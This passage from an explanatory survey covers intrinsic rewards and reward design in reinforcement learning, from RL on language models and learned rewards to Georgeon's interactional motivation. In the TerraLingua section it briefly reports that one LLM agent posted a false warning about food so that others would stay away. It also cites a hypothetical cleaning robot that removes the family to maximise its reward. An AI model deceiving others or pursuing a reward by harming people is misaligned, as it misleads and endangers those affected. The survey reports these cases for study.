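A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may teach it something new, or only make it more likely to use what it already knows. One way to tell which has happened is to allow the model many attempts at a problem. A model that solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts has about an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16. Training that raises its success rate to 60 percent makes it far more reliable, but the model could already solve the problem.

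Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that training on checkable answers improved success on the first attempt but not over many attempts. This suggests that the training mainly makes good answers easier to obtain, and may even narrow the range of problems the model can solve.

Dai and colleagues' results are less clear. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 8.4 percent of the 2024 AIME problems in 16 attempts, compared with 41.9 percent after GRPO and 48.5 percent with the curiosity bonus. The model may have acquired new abilities, but 16 attempts may be too few to show everything the original model could do, and a base model can also fail because it doesn't present its answer as the test requires.

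The case is stronger for confidence rewards, because self-certainty contains no information about which answers are correct. Any mathematical knowledge behind the improvement must already have been in the model or in the wording of the problems. Zhang and colleagues found that the early gains came mainly from better instruction following, while reasoning improved only a little.

The code executor in Absolute Zero does give the model new information, since its output can contradict the model's predictions. But the model's earlier knowledge still mattered. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder scored 3.6 percentage points below the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics before training and 0.7 points above it afterward, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues attribute to the Coder model's stronger programming ability. They tested each model with a single answer per problem, so their results don't show how many problems it could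 have solved before training if given more attempts.

### What language-model agents do without a goal

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models receive no reward of any kind and their weights never change. Twenty agents, each controlled by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, live on a 50-by-50 grid with scarce food. They lose one unit of energy per step and die when it runs out or after 100 steps. They can move, send messages, give or take energy, produce offspring and leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to find.

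The researchers compared three versions of the agents' instructions. The "minimal" version ended by telling them they had "no set goal" and could choose their own, with suggestions such as exploring, cooperating and fighting. The "creative" version ended by telling them they wanted to create and innovate. The "no motivation" version gave only the rules. The researchers ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps per run.

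| Ending of the instructions | Average survival of the population | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1,671 steps | 5.31 |
| No motivation | 1,590 steps | 2.33 |
| Creative | 108 steps | 9.62 |

The creative agents wrote the most but neglected food and reproduction, so their populations soon died out. Agents given no motivational instruction wrote less than half as much as those given the minimal version, but their populations survived almost as long.

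An ordinary reinforcement learning agent whose reward is always zero has no reason to prefer finding food to standing still, but the language-model agents did have such preferences. In every condition they communicated, planned, explored and shared energy, while conflict was rare. One agent posted a false warning about poor food supplies in the south and explained in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep others away.

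These preferences came from people, through the prompt and the model's training. The "no motivation" instructions left out the designer's goal but still called each agent an "autonomous living being" and explained what would kill it. Each agent also had personality traits, such as how curious, dominant or eager to reproduce it was. The model had already learned from human texts in which people look for food, help their friends and fear death. The researchers attribute the agents' tendency to cooperate to earlier training on human preferences, which rewards models for the kinds of answers people like.

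## Who chooses the intrinsic reward

A person still has to write the formula for a curiosity reward, even though it doesn't refer to points or finishing lines. One objection to intrinsic motivation is that it only replaces a reward for one task with a hand-assigned reward that covers many. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) partly agree in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, observing that designers usually write task-independent rewards by hand too, and that these rewards often fit poorly with the task the agent has to solve.

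A general formula saves work, since Burda and colleagues used one kind of curiosity reward in all 54 of their environments. But the mixed results of exploration bonuses across Atari games show that somebody still has to match the formula to the environment. Researchers have tried to automate that task since 2009.

### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, yet animals also enjoy eating, playing and exploring. The researchers therefore separated two jobs that a task reward usually does at once. A fitness function F judges a whole life after it has ended, and a reward function r guides the agent's learning during that life. The best reward is

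r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

Here R is the set of candidate reward functions, and h is the history of a life in which the agent learns from r. The average E covers many lives in environments drawn at random. The search works as follows:

1. The program picks a reward function from R.
2. It puts an untrained agent into a random environment, where the agent learns from this reward for its whole life.
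3. It scores the life with F, which the agent never sees.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and averages the scores.
5. It does the same for the other candidates and keeps the reward with the highest average.

In the best-known experiment, the agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always held food. After opening one, the agent had one step to eat the food before it escaped, and the open box then had a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. The agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate. The boxes stayed in place during a life but could be in different corners in the next. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life.

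The program tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In the version with late food, the best one gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 when it had just eaten, −0.01 when it was hungry and a box was half open, and −0.05 the rest of the time. Opening a box therefore earned 0.04 more than wandering about hungry, although it added nothing to fitness by itself. By the time the food arrived, the agent had practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps. An agent with the best reward function based only on eating did not begin to learn the connection between boxes and food until then.

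*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes another difference. The agent rewarded only for eating usually waited beside one box for it to close, which took ten steps on average. The agent with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes, which was usually quicker. Agents with some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

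A second experiment from 2009 shows how precise this balance can be. Food was in one corner and water in another, and a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Only eating counted towards fitness, but every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on eating also penalized thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. Agents penalized too heavily for thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

### Why fitness was a poor reward

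The fitness-based reward is itself one of the candidates, so the best candidate can never do worse than it. How much better it does depends on the agent's limitations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with unlimited time, a full view of the state and a suitable learning algorithm could learn the best behaviour from a reward given only for eating. Their agents had short lives, and in one experiment they also had a poor model of the world.

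In that experiment, an agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent could see the worm only when standing on it. The agent planned with a learned model that treated its current observation as the full state, although the environment was a POMDP. The program searched for the best weights in

r = β₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

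where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The second term is 0 for an action the agent has just taken, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (actions not taken recently) | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

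The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one acting at random. Its model predicted food in places where it had eaten before, so it got stuck there. The best reward gave much more weight to neglected actions than to eating, and an agent given that reward kept checking the corridors in turn. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for an agent's limitations.

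But the idea of rewarding novelty came from the researchers. They included the second term because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the program only set its weight. They also wrote the fitness function and chose the environments. The search also takes a lot of computation, even in a world with 36 squares. Trying 54,000 rewards for 200 lives of 20,000 steps each takes 216 billion steps.

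*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection by simulating birth and death. Agents inherit their reward functions with small mutations. Too much food stopped evolution, while scarcer food that occasionally changed location led to smaller rewards for movement. The designer of such a simulation influences the agents' preferences by deciding how much food there is and where it appears.

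### Learning the reward by gradient

A program can't try every setting of a neural network with thousands of weights. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, therefore improve the reward a little at a time. Their agent has one set of weights, θ, for its policy and another, η, for its intrinsic reward:

1. The agent plays and adjusts θ to increase the usual weighted sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward, which gives an updated policy θ′.
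2. The program calculates how a small change in η would have changed θ′, and how that change in θ′ would have affected the extrinsic reward.
3. It adjusts η to increase the extrinsic reward alone.

If J is the expected extrinsic return, step 2 is an application of the chain rule:

∂J/∂η = (∂J/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂η)

The researchers tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The learned reward improved the score in most games. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for the agent with the learned reward and reported the best, while the ordinary agent used standard settings.

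In the 2019 paper, Zheng and colleagues extended the method to an agent's whole life, which contains many episodes. Each life begins with a new random policy, so only the reward function carries over from one life to the next. The agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone. The reward function takes the agent's entire history as input, including the extrinsic rewards so far, and is trained to increase the extrinsic return of the whole life. Tracing the effect of a reward through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so the method traces it through a limited number and uses a second network to estimate the rest.

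In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of empty rooms. The goal stayed in place for each lifetime of 200 episodes and moved before the next. A useful reward must first encourage the agent to visit new places, and then to keep returning to the goal once it has found it. The learned reward encouraged both, although nobody had written a novelty bonus into it. In other tests, it captured knowledge about upcoming changes in the environment.

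The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of learning agent and in environments where actions had different effects, but copied policies did not transfer well. Zheng and colleagues explain that a policy stores how to act, while a reward stores what to aim for. For example, if somebody swaps the left and right controls, a habit of pressing "left" takes the agent the wrong way, but a reward for reaching the goal is still useful. However, a reward takes longer to help, because the agent has to learn from it before its behaviour changes.

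These researchers use "intrinsic" for any reward that helps the agent learn and doesn't define the task. Their intrinsic reward still depends on the task, because the program trains it on the extrinsic reward, and any mistake in the extrinsic reward carries over. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, a method like this could find an intrinsic reward that helped the boat learn sooner to circle in its lagoon.

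### When a bonus changes the best policy

Suppose an agent starts in room A and can move to room B. From B it can return to A or leave through an exit, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to go straight to the exit, which gives a return of 0.9. Suppose the designer then adds a bonus of 0.3 every time the agent enters B, to help it towards the exit. Going straight to the exit is now worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, but moving back and forth between the rooms forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so the best policy never uses the exit.

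Potential-based shaping, the remedy mentioned earlier for the circling boat, avoids this problem. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that adding its reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), never changes which policy is best. If the potential Φ in the example is 0.3 in room B and 0 everywhere else, entering B adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 0.3.

| Reward | Return for going to the exit | Return for moving back and forth |
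|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.90 | 0 |
| With a bonus of 0.3 for entering B | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| With potential-based shaping | 0.90 | 0 |

The agent still gets an early reward for moving towards the exit, but it has to give it back on leaving B. In general, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If an episode ends, its final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise, the agent might choose one ending over another because of the final state's potential.

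Most exploration bonuses don't have this form, so they can change the best policy for as long as they last. Caron and colleagues point out that adding a weighted bonus is like maximising the task reward while requiring the agent to collect at least a certain amount of intrinsic reward. The designer who sets the weight in effect decides how much exploration to require.

Singh and colleagues argue that the guarantee makes potential-based shaping less useful for limited agents. Shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates, which further learning gradually overwrites. In the box experiment with late food, the agent might have stopped opening boxes before the food appeared. In the worm experiment, the agent needed a permanent incentive to explore, which shaping cannot provide. A designer who trusts the task reward and the learning algorithm has good reason to keep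 the best policy unchanged. But if the agent can't learn that policy, a reward that makes a different policy optimal may produce better behaviour.

### Can a reward express every goal?

All these methods assume that a single number can represent what the agent should achieve. This assumption is explicit in the reward hypothesis, associated with Richard Sutton, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

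*Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To maximise it, the robot would need to recognise dirty dishes, remember where things belong, understand conversations that predict a future mess and persuade children to make less of one. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the dishes, the pets and the family. Somebody has to tell it what it must not do, and check those rules again whenever the household gets a new pet or baby.

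Glukhov's example is a strong argument against that reward, but a better reward might forbid the harm. Glukhov accepts that designers could build the constraints into the reward, but argues that they would then supply part of the intelligence that the reward was supposed to produce. The worm experiment also suggests that a simple reward may not be enough for a weak learner. A defender of *Reward is enough* could answer that an agent with a better memory might have learned to search the corridors with only the reward for eating.

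Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, examine the narrower claim about goals, the reward hypothesis, and argue for stating it more carefully rather than rejecting it. The other two "dogmas" they criticise are the field's focus on environments at the expense of agents and its treatment of learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop.

They rely on a 2023 result by Michael Bowling and colleagues, who identified the conditions under which a reward that depends on the current state and action can represent a set of preferences. The preferences must satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

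- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

The fifth concerns time. Roughly, it requires that delaying two futures by the same step shrinks the difference between them by the factor γ.

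Abel and colleagues doubt that every reasonable goal satisfies these axioms. The completeness axiom requires a definite comparison between happiness and justice, or between a walk on the beach and breakfast. Anyone who combines such things in a reward has to set an exchange rate between them, even if no rate is correct. An exploration bonus has the same problem, since its weight sets an exchange rate between learning and points.

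In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais found a conflict with the independence axiom. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Let u(x) be the reward for a prize of x million dollars, with u(0) = 0. The first choice implies that 0.11 · u(1) is greater than 0.10 · u(5), and the second implies that it is smaller. No assignment of rewards to the prizes can therefore lead an agent that maximises its expected total reward to make both choices.

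A designer might be happy to build an agent without such preferences. The result is more of a problem when the goal itself involves caution or several separate criteria. Abel and colleagues suggest considering constraints, logical goals or several rewards at once. Georgeon objects instead to defining reward on states of the world.

### Where an agent's objectives could come from

Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that nature does not give animals a reward signal. An animal that tastes an apple or feels warmth has to work out for itself what these sensations are worth. They also note that most artificial agents with intrinsic rewards still receive a reward from outside, so the question of where rewards come from is only partly answered.

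They suggest that animals have set points, or desired values, for internal quantities such as food and water, and that reward is the reduction in the distance to them:

r = ‖θ* − θ‖ − ‖θ* − θ′‖

Here θ* is the desired state, θ is the present state and θ′ is the state after the action. If an animal is four units short of water and three short of food, its distance from the set point is √(4² + 3²) = 5. One unit of water reduces this to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it only to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53, so the animal drinks first. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people also learn set points for things like money and professional status. An artificial agent could calculate its rewards the same way, but its designer would have to provide the set points or a way to learn them.

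Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, answer Abel and colleagues with an account based on evolution. Evolution has produced flight, vision and hearing without a separate reward for each, because it applies one minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age. Unlike a reward to be maximised, this criterion only has to be met. They argue that it is enough to meet many objectives at once if the process keeps generating new variations.

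Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that something similar could happen within a single brain. Patterns of neural activity might copy themselves with variations and compete, and some could act as reward functions, so an individual could acquire new rewards during its lifetime. Hamidi and Deacon admit these mechanisms are hypothetical. They also argue that evolution can't explain agency itself, because natural selection requires organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. A program has no need to maintain or reproduce itself unless somebody gives it a limited supply of energy and a way to die.

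Gershman looks for the source of objectives inside the individual agent. The agent chooses its goals using a "subjective function", a higher-level objective that depends on the agent's own state. Gershman wants this function to lead the agent to a wide range of goals, move it on quickly from those it has achieved, and reuse calculations it already makes. The agent should also find it hard to game the function by deceiving itself, and the function's results shouldn't depend too much on how the designer describes the state.

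Gershman's formula for choosing goals, U = V − V̂, comes from adding up the agent's future prediction errors,

δ = R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where R is the reward for reaching the chosen goal and V̂ is again the agent's estimate of its return. The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, with V̂ as the potential. They cancel in the same way, so as long as V̂ stays fixed, the best way to reach a given goal doesn't change. The estimates do affect which goal the agent chooses.

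Gershman cites findings from psychology that fit this idea. For example, people often prefer payments that increase over time, even when the total is lower. These findings make the theory more plausible as an account of people, but they don't show that it would keep an artificial agent learning indefinitely.

### What the designer still chooses

Each approach relieves the designer of some decisions but leaves others.

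| Approach | What the designer no longer has to write | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed curiosity formula | A reward for each task | The formula, and often its weight and the features it uses |
| Search for the best reward | The values in the reward function | The fitness function, the environments and the candidate rewards |
| Reward learned by gradient | The content of the intrinsic reward | The extrinsic reward and the range of tasks |
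| Simulated birth and death | The values in the reward function | The food supply and the rules for birth and death |
| Potential-based shaping | Safeguards against changing the best policy | The task reward and the potential |
| Set points | A separate reward for each useful action | The internal quantities and their desired values, or a way to learn them |
| Subjective function | The choice of which goal to pursue | The rule for choosing and the set of possible goals |

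The remaining decisions can be easier. Counting meals is simpler than working out that an agent should get 0.04 more reward when a box is half open, and the same count works wherever the boxes are. But the designer knows less about what the agent will come to prefer. Singh and colleagues had to run the search to learn how much their agent should value an opened box.

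## What interactional motivation is

The computer scientist Olivier Georgeon objects to rewarding an agent for reaching particular states of the world, because animals never have direct access to such states. In the 2012 paper *Interactional Motivation in Artificial Systems*, Georgeon, James Marshall and Simon Gay proposed an agent that acts for the sake of the interaction rather than the value of its outcome. An interaction, such as "move forward and bump", combines what the agent tries with the feedback it gets.

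The three authors class the agent's motivation as self-motivation, on the same level as curiosity, because it doesn't refer to the environment's state. Unlike curiosity, it lets the designer specify "the agent's inborn value system explicitly". The designer gives each basic interaction a valence, a fixed number that represents how much the agent likes or dislikes it.

### Valuing eating instead of food

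*Interactional motivation in agents and robots*, a lesson in Georgeon's online IDEAL Course, explains the idea with an agent that looks for food. In the lesson's account of reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward r(s) that is positive in states where the agent has reached food. With a physical robot, the experimenter or an automatic device presses a "reward button" when the robot reaches the goal.

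With interactional motivation, the designer instead defines an interaction for eating, which consists of biting something and tasting good food, and gives it a positive valence. The agent has no list of edible objects or places where food is found. If a new kind of food appears, the agent can discover it by biting it, and the designer doesn't have to change any valences.

An animal's sense of taste determines what tastes good, but in a simulation the designer still has to write that rule. *Artificial Interactionism* (Guillermin and Georgeon, 2022) describes simulated sharks that register "eat" whenever they swim into a violet patch. The sharks aren't told in advance that violet means food, because the designer has put that definition in the program that runs their world instead of in their reward.

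### Intended and enacted interactions

Guillermin and Georgeon describe the system with a tuple, or ordered list, of four parts: (S, I, q, v). S contains the states the environment can be in, and I contains the primitive interactions, which the designer defines in advance. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent chooses an intended interaction i from I.
2. The environment moves from state s to state s′ with probability q(s′ | s, i).
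3. The agent receives an enacted interaction e, also from I, with probability v(e | s, i).
4. If e is the same as i, the attempt has succeeded. Otherwise it has failed.

The course uses v for valence, but v stands for a probability here, so let val(i) be the valence of interaction i. Suppose "move forward freely" has a valence of 5 and "move forward and bump" has −10. An agent that faces a wall and intends to move freely will enact the bump, so it gets −10.

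Valences are part of the rule the agent uses to choose among the interactions it has learned, not part of the tuple. Guillermin and Georgeon note that other rules would fit the same scheme. An agent that picks interactions it has rarely chosen in its present situation would look curious, while one that chooses by valence would seem to seek pleasure.

*Autonomous construction and exploitation of a spatial memory by a self-motivated agent* (Gay, Mille and colleagues, 2016) defines an interaction as a pair made of an action and a result. The set I contains every such pair, so three movements and two possible results give six interactions. The agent may send the same command to its motors whether it intends "move forward freely" or "move forward and bump", so an intended interaction amounts to an action plus a prediction of its result. On a robot, a primitive interaction can also be a longer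 routine, such as moving a touch sensor for a set time while its signal stays within a certain range.

Guillermin and Georgeon list three differences between this scheme and a typical POMDP:

- The cycle starts from the agent and not from the environment.
- The agent's input and output belong to the same set I, whereas a POMDP has one set of observations and another of actions.
- The scheme has no reward defined as a function of the states.

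They argue that where the cycle starts changes what the input means, though they acknowledge that the starting point may seem unimportant when the cycle repeats endlessly. If the agent acts first, its input is feedback on what it has just tried, not a description of the world.

### A program with two interactions

The IDEAL Course's *Implementation of interactional motivation* reduces the idea to a program of 16 lines. The agent can perform two "experiments", the course's word for things an agent tries, and each always gives the same result. The designer assigns a valence of −1 to the first experiment with its result, and a valence of 1 to the second. The program then runs like this:

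1. The agent performs the first experiment. Because the interaction has a negative valence, its mood becomes "pained".
2. A pained agent switches, so it performs the second experiment. This interaction has a positive valence, and its mood becomes "pleased".
3. A pleased agent doesn't switch, so it repeats the second experiment for ever.

No variable in the program represents a state of the environment or a goal, but the two numbers still determine which experiment the agent settles on. If the designer swapped them, the agent would never leave the first experiment.

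This agent doesn't try to get the highest total either. According to the course, it sticks to the first interaction with a positive valence and, if every valence is negative, keeps trying others indefinitely. With interactions worth −1, 1 and 5, tried in that order, it would keep repeating the one worth 1 and never discover the one worth 5. As an exercise, students add boredom, so that the agent sometimes leaves a pleasant interaction even though it has learned that the alternative may be painful. They decide whether boredom comes from repeating one interaction or from always being pleased, and either answer is acceptable.

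Fixed valences avoid one of curiosity's problems, which is that an agent can be drawn to outcomes just because they are unpredictable. If the designer gives a valence of zero to seeing heads and to seeing tails, the agent has no reason to keep tossing a coin. But a pleasant interaction stays just as pleasant when it becomes familiar, so an agent with only valences has no incentive to explore beyond pleasant interactions.

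### Why start from interactions?

The choice of interactions as the basic unit comes from psychology and philosophy. Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, described an infant's early knowledge as a set of sensorimotor schemes, such as reaching for an object and feeling it in the hand. In such a scheme, perceiving and acting are parts of one pattern. Georgeon's primitive interactions are meant to be the machine equivalent of these schemes.

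Guillermin and Georgeon contrast this with what they call "isolated perception", in which an agent first receives a description of the world and only then thinks and acts. Their example is a program that learns Atari games from the screen and is given both the picture of the game and its reward ready-made. They make the same complaint about earlier programs inspired by Piaget. Gary Drescher's, for instance, stored each scheme as a perception, an action and a second perception, so it still represented perceptions separately. Their own agent stores pairs of interactions instead.

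A related influence is the enactive approach to the mind, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in 1991. On this view, an organism perceives by acting and by knowing how its actions change what it senses. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) gives several examples: moving the eyes left makes objects shift right in the visual field, turning the head helps to locate a sound, and a hand has to move across a surface to feel its texture. Because a hand at rest might not feel the ridges on a surface, "move the hand and feel ridges" is a natural unit for a theory like this.

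Georgeon and David Aha took the idea furthest in 2013 with *The Radical Interactionism Conceptual Commitment*, which replaces observation and action with sensorimotor interaction. On a research blog, Georgeon (2013) described this as the point "where I turn radical". *An Enactive Approach to Autonomous Agent and Robot Learning*, also from 2013, introduced the name "Enactive Markov Decision Process" for a model in which the agent tries a scheme and learns from the environment whether it enacted that scheme or a different one. Researchers still use the approach, for example Gay, Suro and Jamont (2025).

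In radical interactionism, the learning part of the agent handles actions and results only as pairs. Gay and colleagues' formulas still begin with a set of actions and a set of results, and the designer has to specify both before pairing them.

These theories give a reason to describe an agent through its interactions, but not to assign any interaction a particular value. In enactive thinking, things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. Rafiee and Sutton ask separately whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour as it acts and whether the standard it uses comes from the agent itself. They find that reinforcement learning meets the first requirement but not the second, because the reward function comes from outside the agent.

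Interactional motivation does no better by that test. A robot with a valence of −10 for bumping avoids walls because somebody chose that number, whether or not a bump would damage the robot. Rafiee and Sutton also include POMDPs among the models that capture part of the link between action and perception, so a designer who accepts the enactive view may not have to abandon the standard model.

### Between extrinsic and intrinsic

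Georgeon and Sakellariou, in *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, consider interactional motivation neither purely extrinsic nor purely intrinsic. It isn't purely extrinsic because the designer doesn't attach a reward to an object in the environment. But it results from pairing a particular agent with a particular environment, so it isn't purely intrinsic as curiosity is.

They illustrate this with an agent that can move forward and turn. If turning has a negative valence and moving forward a positive one, the agent mostly moves forward, and turns only so that it can keep moving forward or avoid something worse, such as hitting a wall. If turning had a positive valence, the agent would learn to spin on the spot. Georgeon and Sakellariou say that the designer chooses the values "to generate interesting behaviors", and that these values have to suit the environment. They assume that in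 animals, evolution has fitted the values to the environment. The valences therefore reflect the designer's knowledge of the agent's environment, even though the learning program itself may contain none.

Interactional motivation can fairly be described as between intrinsic and extrinsic, because whether it counts as intrinsic depends on the definition. An agent that likes eating as such seems to qualify under Ryan and Deci's definition. It does not qualify under Oudeyer and Kaplan's, because a valence for eating is tied to one particular interaction, much as a reward for a full battery is tied to one particular channel.

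The phrase "for the sake of the interaction" describes where the values come from, but an agent may still choose an interaction because of what it can do next. Suppose turning has a valence of −1, and moving freely and bumping have the values given earlier. An agent facing a wall does best to turn and then walk, for a total of −1 + 5 = 4. It turns so that it can then move freely, much as a backgammon player makes an early move that earns nothing by itself. Georgeon and Sakellariou want agents to behave this way and call it "hedonistic temperance".

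### Rewriting the scheme as a POMDP

If the valences work like rewards, the scheme may be an ordinary POMDP under different names. The translation is short:

| Interactional motivation | POMDP |
|---|---|
| Intended interaction i | Action a |
| Enacted interaction e | Observation o |
| Probabilities q of the next state | Transition probabilities T |
| Probabilities v of the enacted interaction | Observation function O |
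| Valence of the enacted interaction | Reward r |

In the standard model, the observation depends on the state after the action, while v depends on the state before it. Including the latest feedback in the state description removes this difference.

Gay and colleagues prefer the word "result" to "observation" because the agent's input depends on its action as well as on the environment, and they expect readers to assume an observation depends on the environment alone. Some authors do use "observation" that way, but the observation function of a POMDP, O(o | s′, a), already includes the action.

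The reward needs more care, since Guillermin and Georgeon insist that their scheme has no reward defined on states. The course's r(s) is a narrow picture of reward, which in standard usage can also depend on the action and the next state. Georgeon, Casado and Matignon give this wider form, r(s, a, s′), in a 2015 paper that Hadfi (2017), in *Active Inference*, reproduces in part. Averaging the valences over the possible feedback produces a reward that depends on the state and the action:

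R(s, i) = Σₑ v(e | s, i) · val(e)

R is −10 when the agent faces a wall and tries to move forward. On a slippery floor where it moves freely 80 percent of the time and otherwise slides into something, R is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2. For any policy, the expected total of R equals the expected total of the valences, so the same policy maximizes both. The valences and the rules of the environment together imply a reward for states, even though the designer never writes one.

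The translation also works in the other direction. A designer can take any POMDP whose reward depends only on the agent's action and observation, pair every action with every observation, and use the reward as the valence of each pair. An Atari player could then have an interaction "press fire and gain 10 points" with a valence of 10, as long as it can sense the points. A robot that can feel its reward button could have a positive valence for "act and feel the button". In both cases, the valence is a reward that the designer has assigned by hand for a task.

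Hadfi (2018), in *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, explicitly writes the valences as a reward function on interactions. In a maze with food, the enactive agent gets 10 for a successful step, −1 for a failed one and −0.3 for a turn. A conventional agent in the same maze gets 5 for reaching food and −9 for an obstacle. None of the enactive agent's valences refers to food, although Hadfi compares how well the two agents forage. Hadfi describes programming such an agent as searching for the motivational values that will reproduce the desired behaviour, which is also what designers of ordinary rewards do.

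### What remains distinctive

Georgeon and Sakellariou anticipate this objection and concede that their approach can be considered a way of learning a policy that tends to maximise a reward function over time. They reply that the traditional algorithms assume too much. An algorithm for a fully visible environment needs states that the agent can recognise. For a POMDP, they argue, the designer must list the possible hidden states in advance and supply a function that evaluates the state the agent believes it is in. Georgeon, Casado and Matignon likewise object that the designer of a POMDP makes a representation of the world beforehand.

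This is a good argument against planners that update a belief with Bayes' rule, since they need the states and probabilities to do it. It is weaker against reinforcement learning in general, because a POMDP describes the problem and an agent can learn in one without being given that description. R2D2, one of the Atari agents described earlier, uses a network with memory to learn from images and scores without a list of hidden states. The interactional tuple also contains a set of states that the agent doesn't have access to.

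The rest of Georgeon and Sakellariou's reply is about terminology. They call the values "proclivities" because "reward" suggests doing something for its outcome. With proclivity, they write, "knowledge follows from action, while, with reward, action follows from knowledge". But a conventional agent that starts without a model of its environment also has to act before it can know anything. They also distinguish between drives, from which an agent may build up goals, and goals that a designer breaks down into smaller ones. They admit that this distinction may seem vague and closer to philosophy than to computer science, but say it changes how people build agents.

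Interactional motivation restricts what the designer can reward. In a general POMDP, a designer can reward a robot for standing on a spot that its sensors can't distinguish from any other. The reward then gives the robot information about its position that its sensors don't. A valence can depend only on an interaction that the agent registers, so it never adds such information. The designer also doesn't need to know the state of the world to calculate the valence, which helps with a physical robot in an unfamiliar building.

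Because input and output share a single set of interactions, the agent's choice already includes a prediction, and it can detect a failure by comparing the interaction it intended with the one it enacted. It can also join enacted interactions into longer sequences and treat these as new interactions to try, which is the basis of Georgeon's learning algorithm.

The approach makes some tasks harder to assign. According to the course, a designer who wants such an agent to perform a predefined task will have to train it rather than program it. Guillermin and Georgeon expect specifying extrinsic goals indirectly to be extremely difficult. In their shark simulation, a user can at most lure the animals somewhere by placing food there. They also claim that the agent's lack of access to the environment's state "forbids" the designer to encode a test for reaching a goal. This claim is too strong, because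 a designer can define an interaction that occurs only when the agent reaches the goal, as the button and the Atari score show. Guillermin and Georgeon acknowledge that by setting valences, the designer "indirectly defines what goals the agent will tend to reach".

Whether an agent's value system is task-specific therefore depends on the interactions and valences its designer picks. The formalism allows valences for eating and bumping, which could serve in many environments and for many purposes, but it also allows a valence for "step forward and find the exit", which encodes success in one task.

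## How an interactionally motivated agent learns

A valence fixes how much an interaction is worth, but the agent still has to learn when it can perform that interaction and what has to come first. Georgeon and Ritter (2011), in *An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition*, describe an algorithm for learning this, which Georgeon's later agents extend. The agent that runs it, called Ernest, joins interactions into sequences. It uses these sequences to recognise its situation and also tries them as new interactions.

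### Ernest's world and memory

Ernest moves around a small grid in which a path of empty squares circles a central wall. The squares are unlabeled, and Ernest cannot tell many of them apart. It can try four actions, and after each one the environment returns a single bit indicating success or failure.

| Attempt | What happens | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | Moves one square | 5 |
| Move forward | Bumps into a wall | −5 |
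| Turn left or turn right | Turns | −1 |
| Touch the square ahead | Feels a wall | −1 |
| Touch the square ahead | Feels an empty square | 0 |

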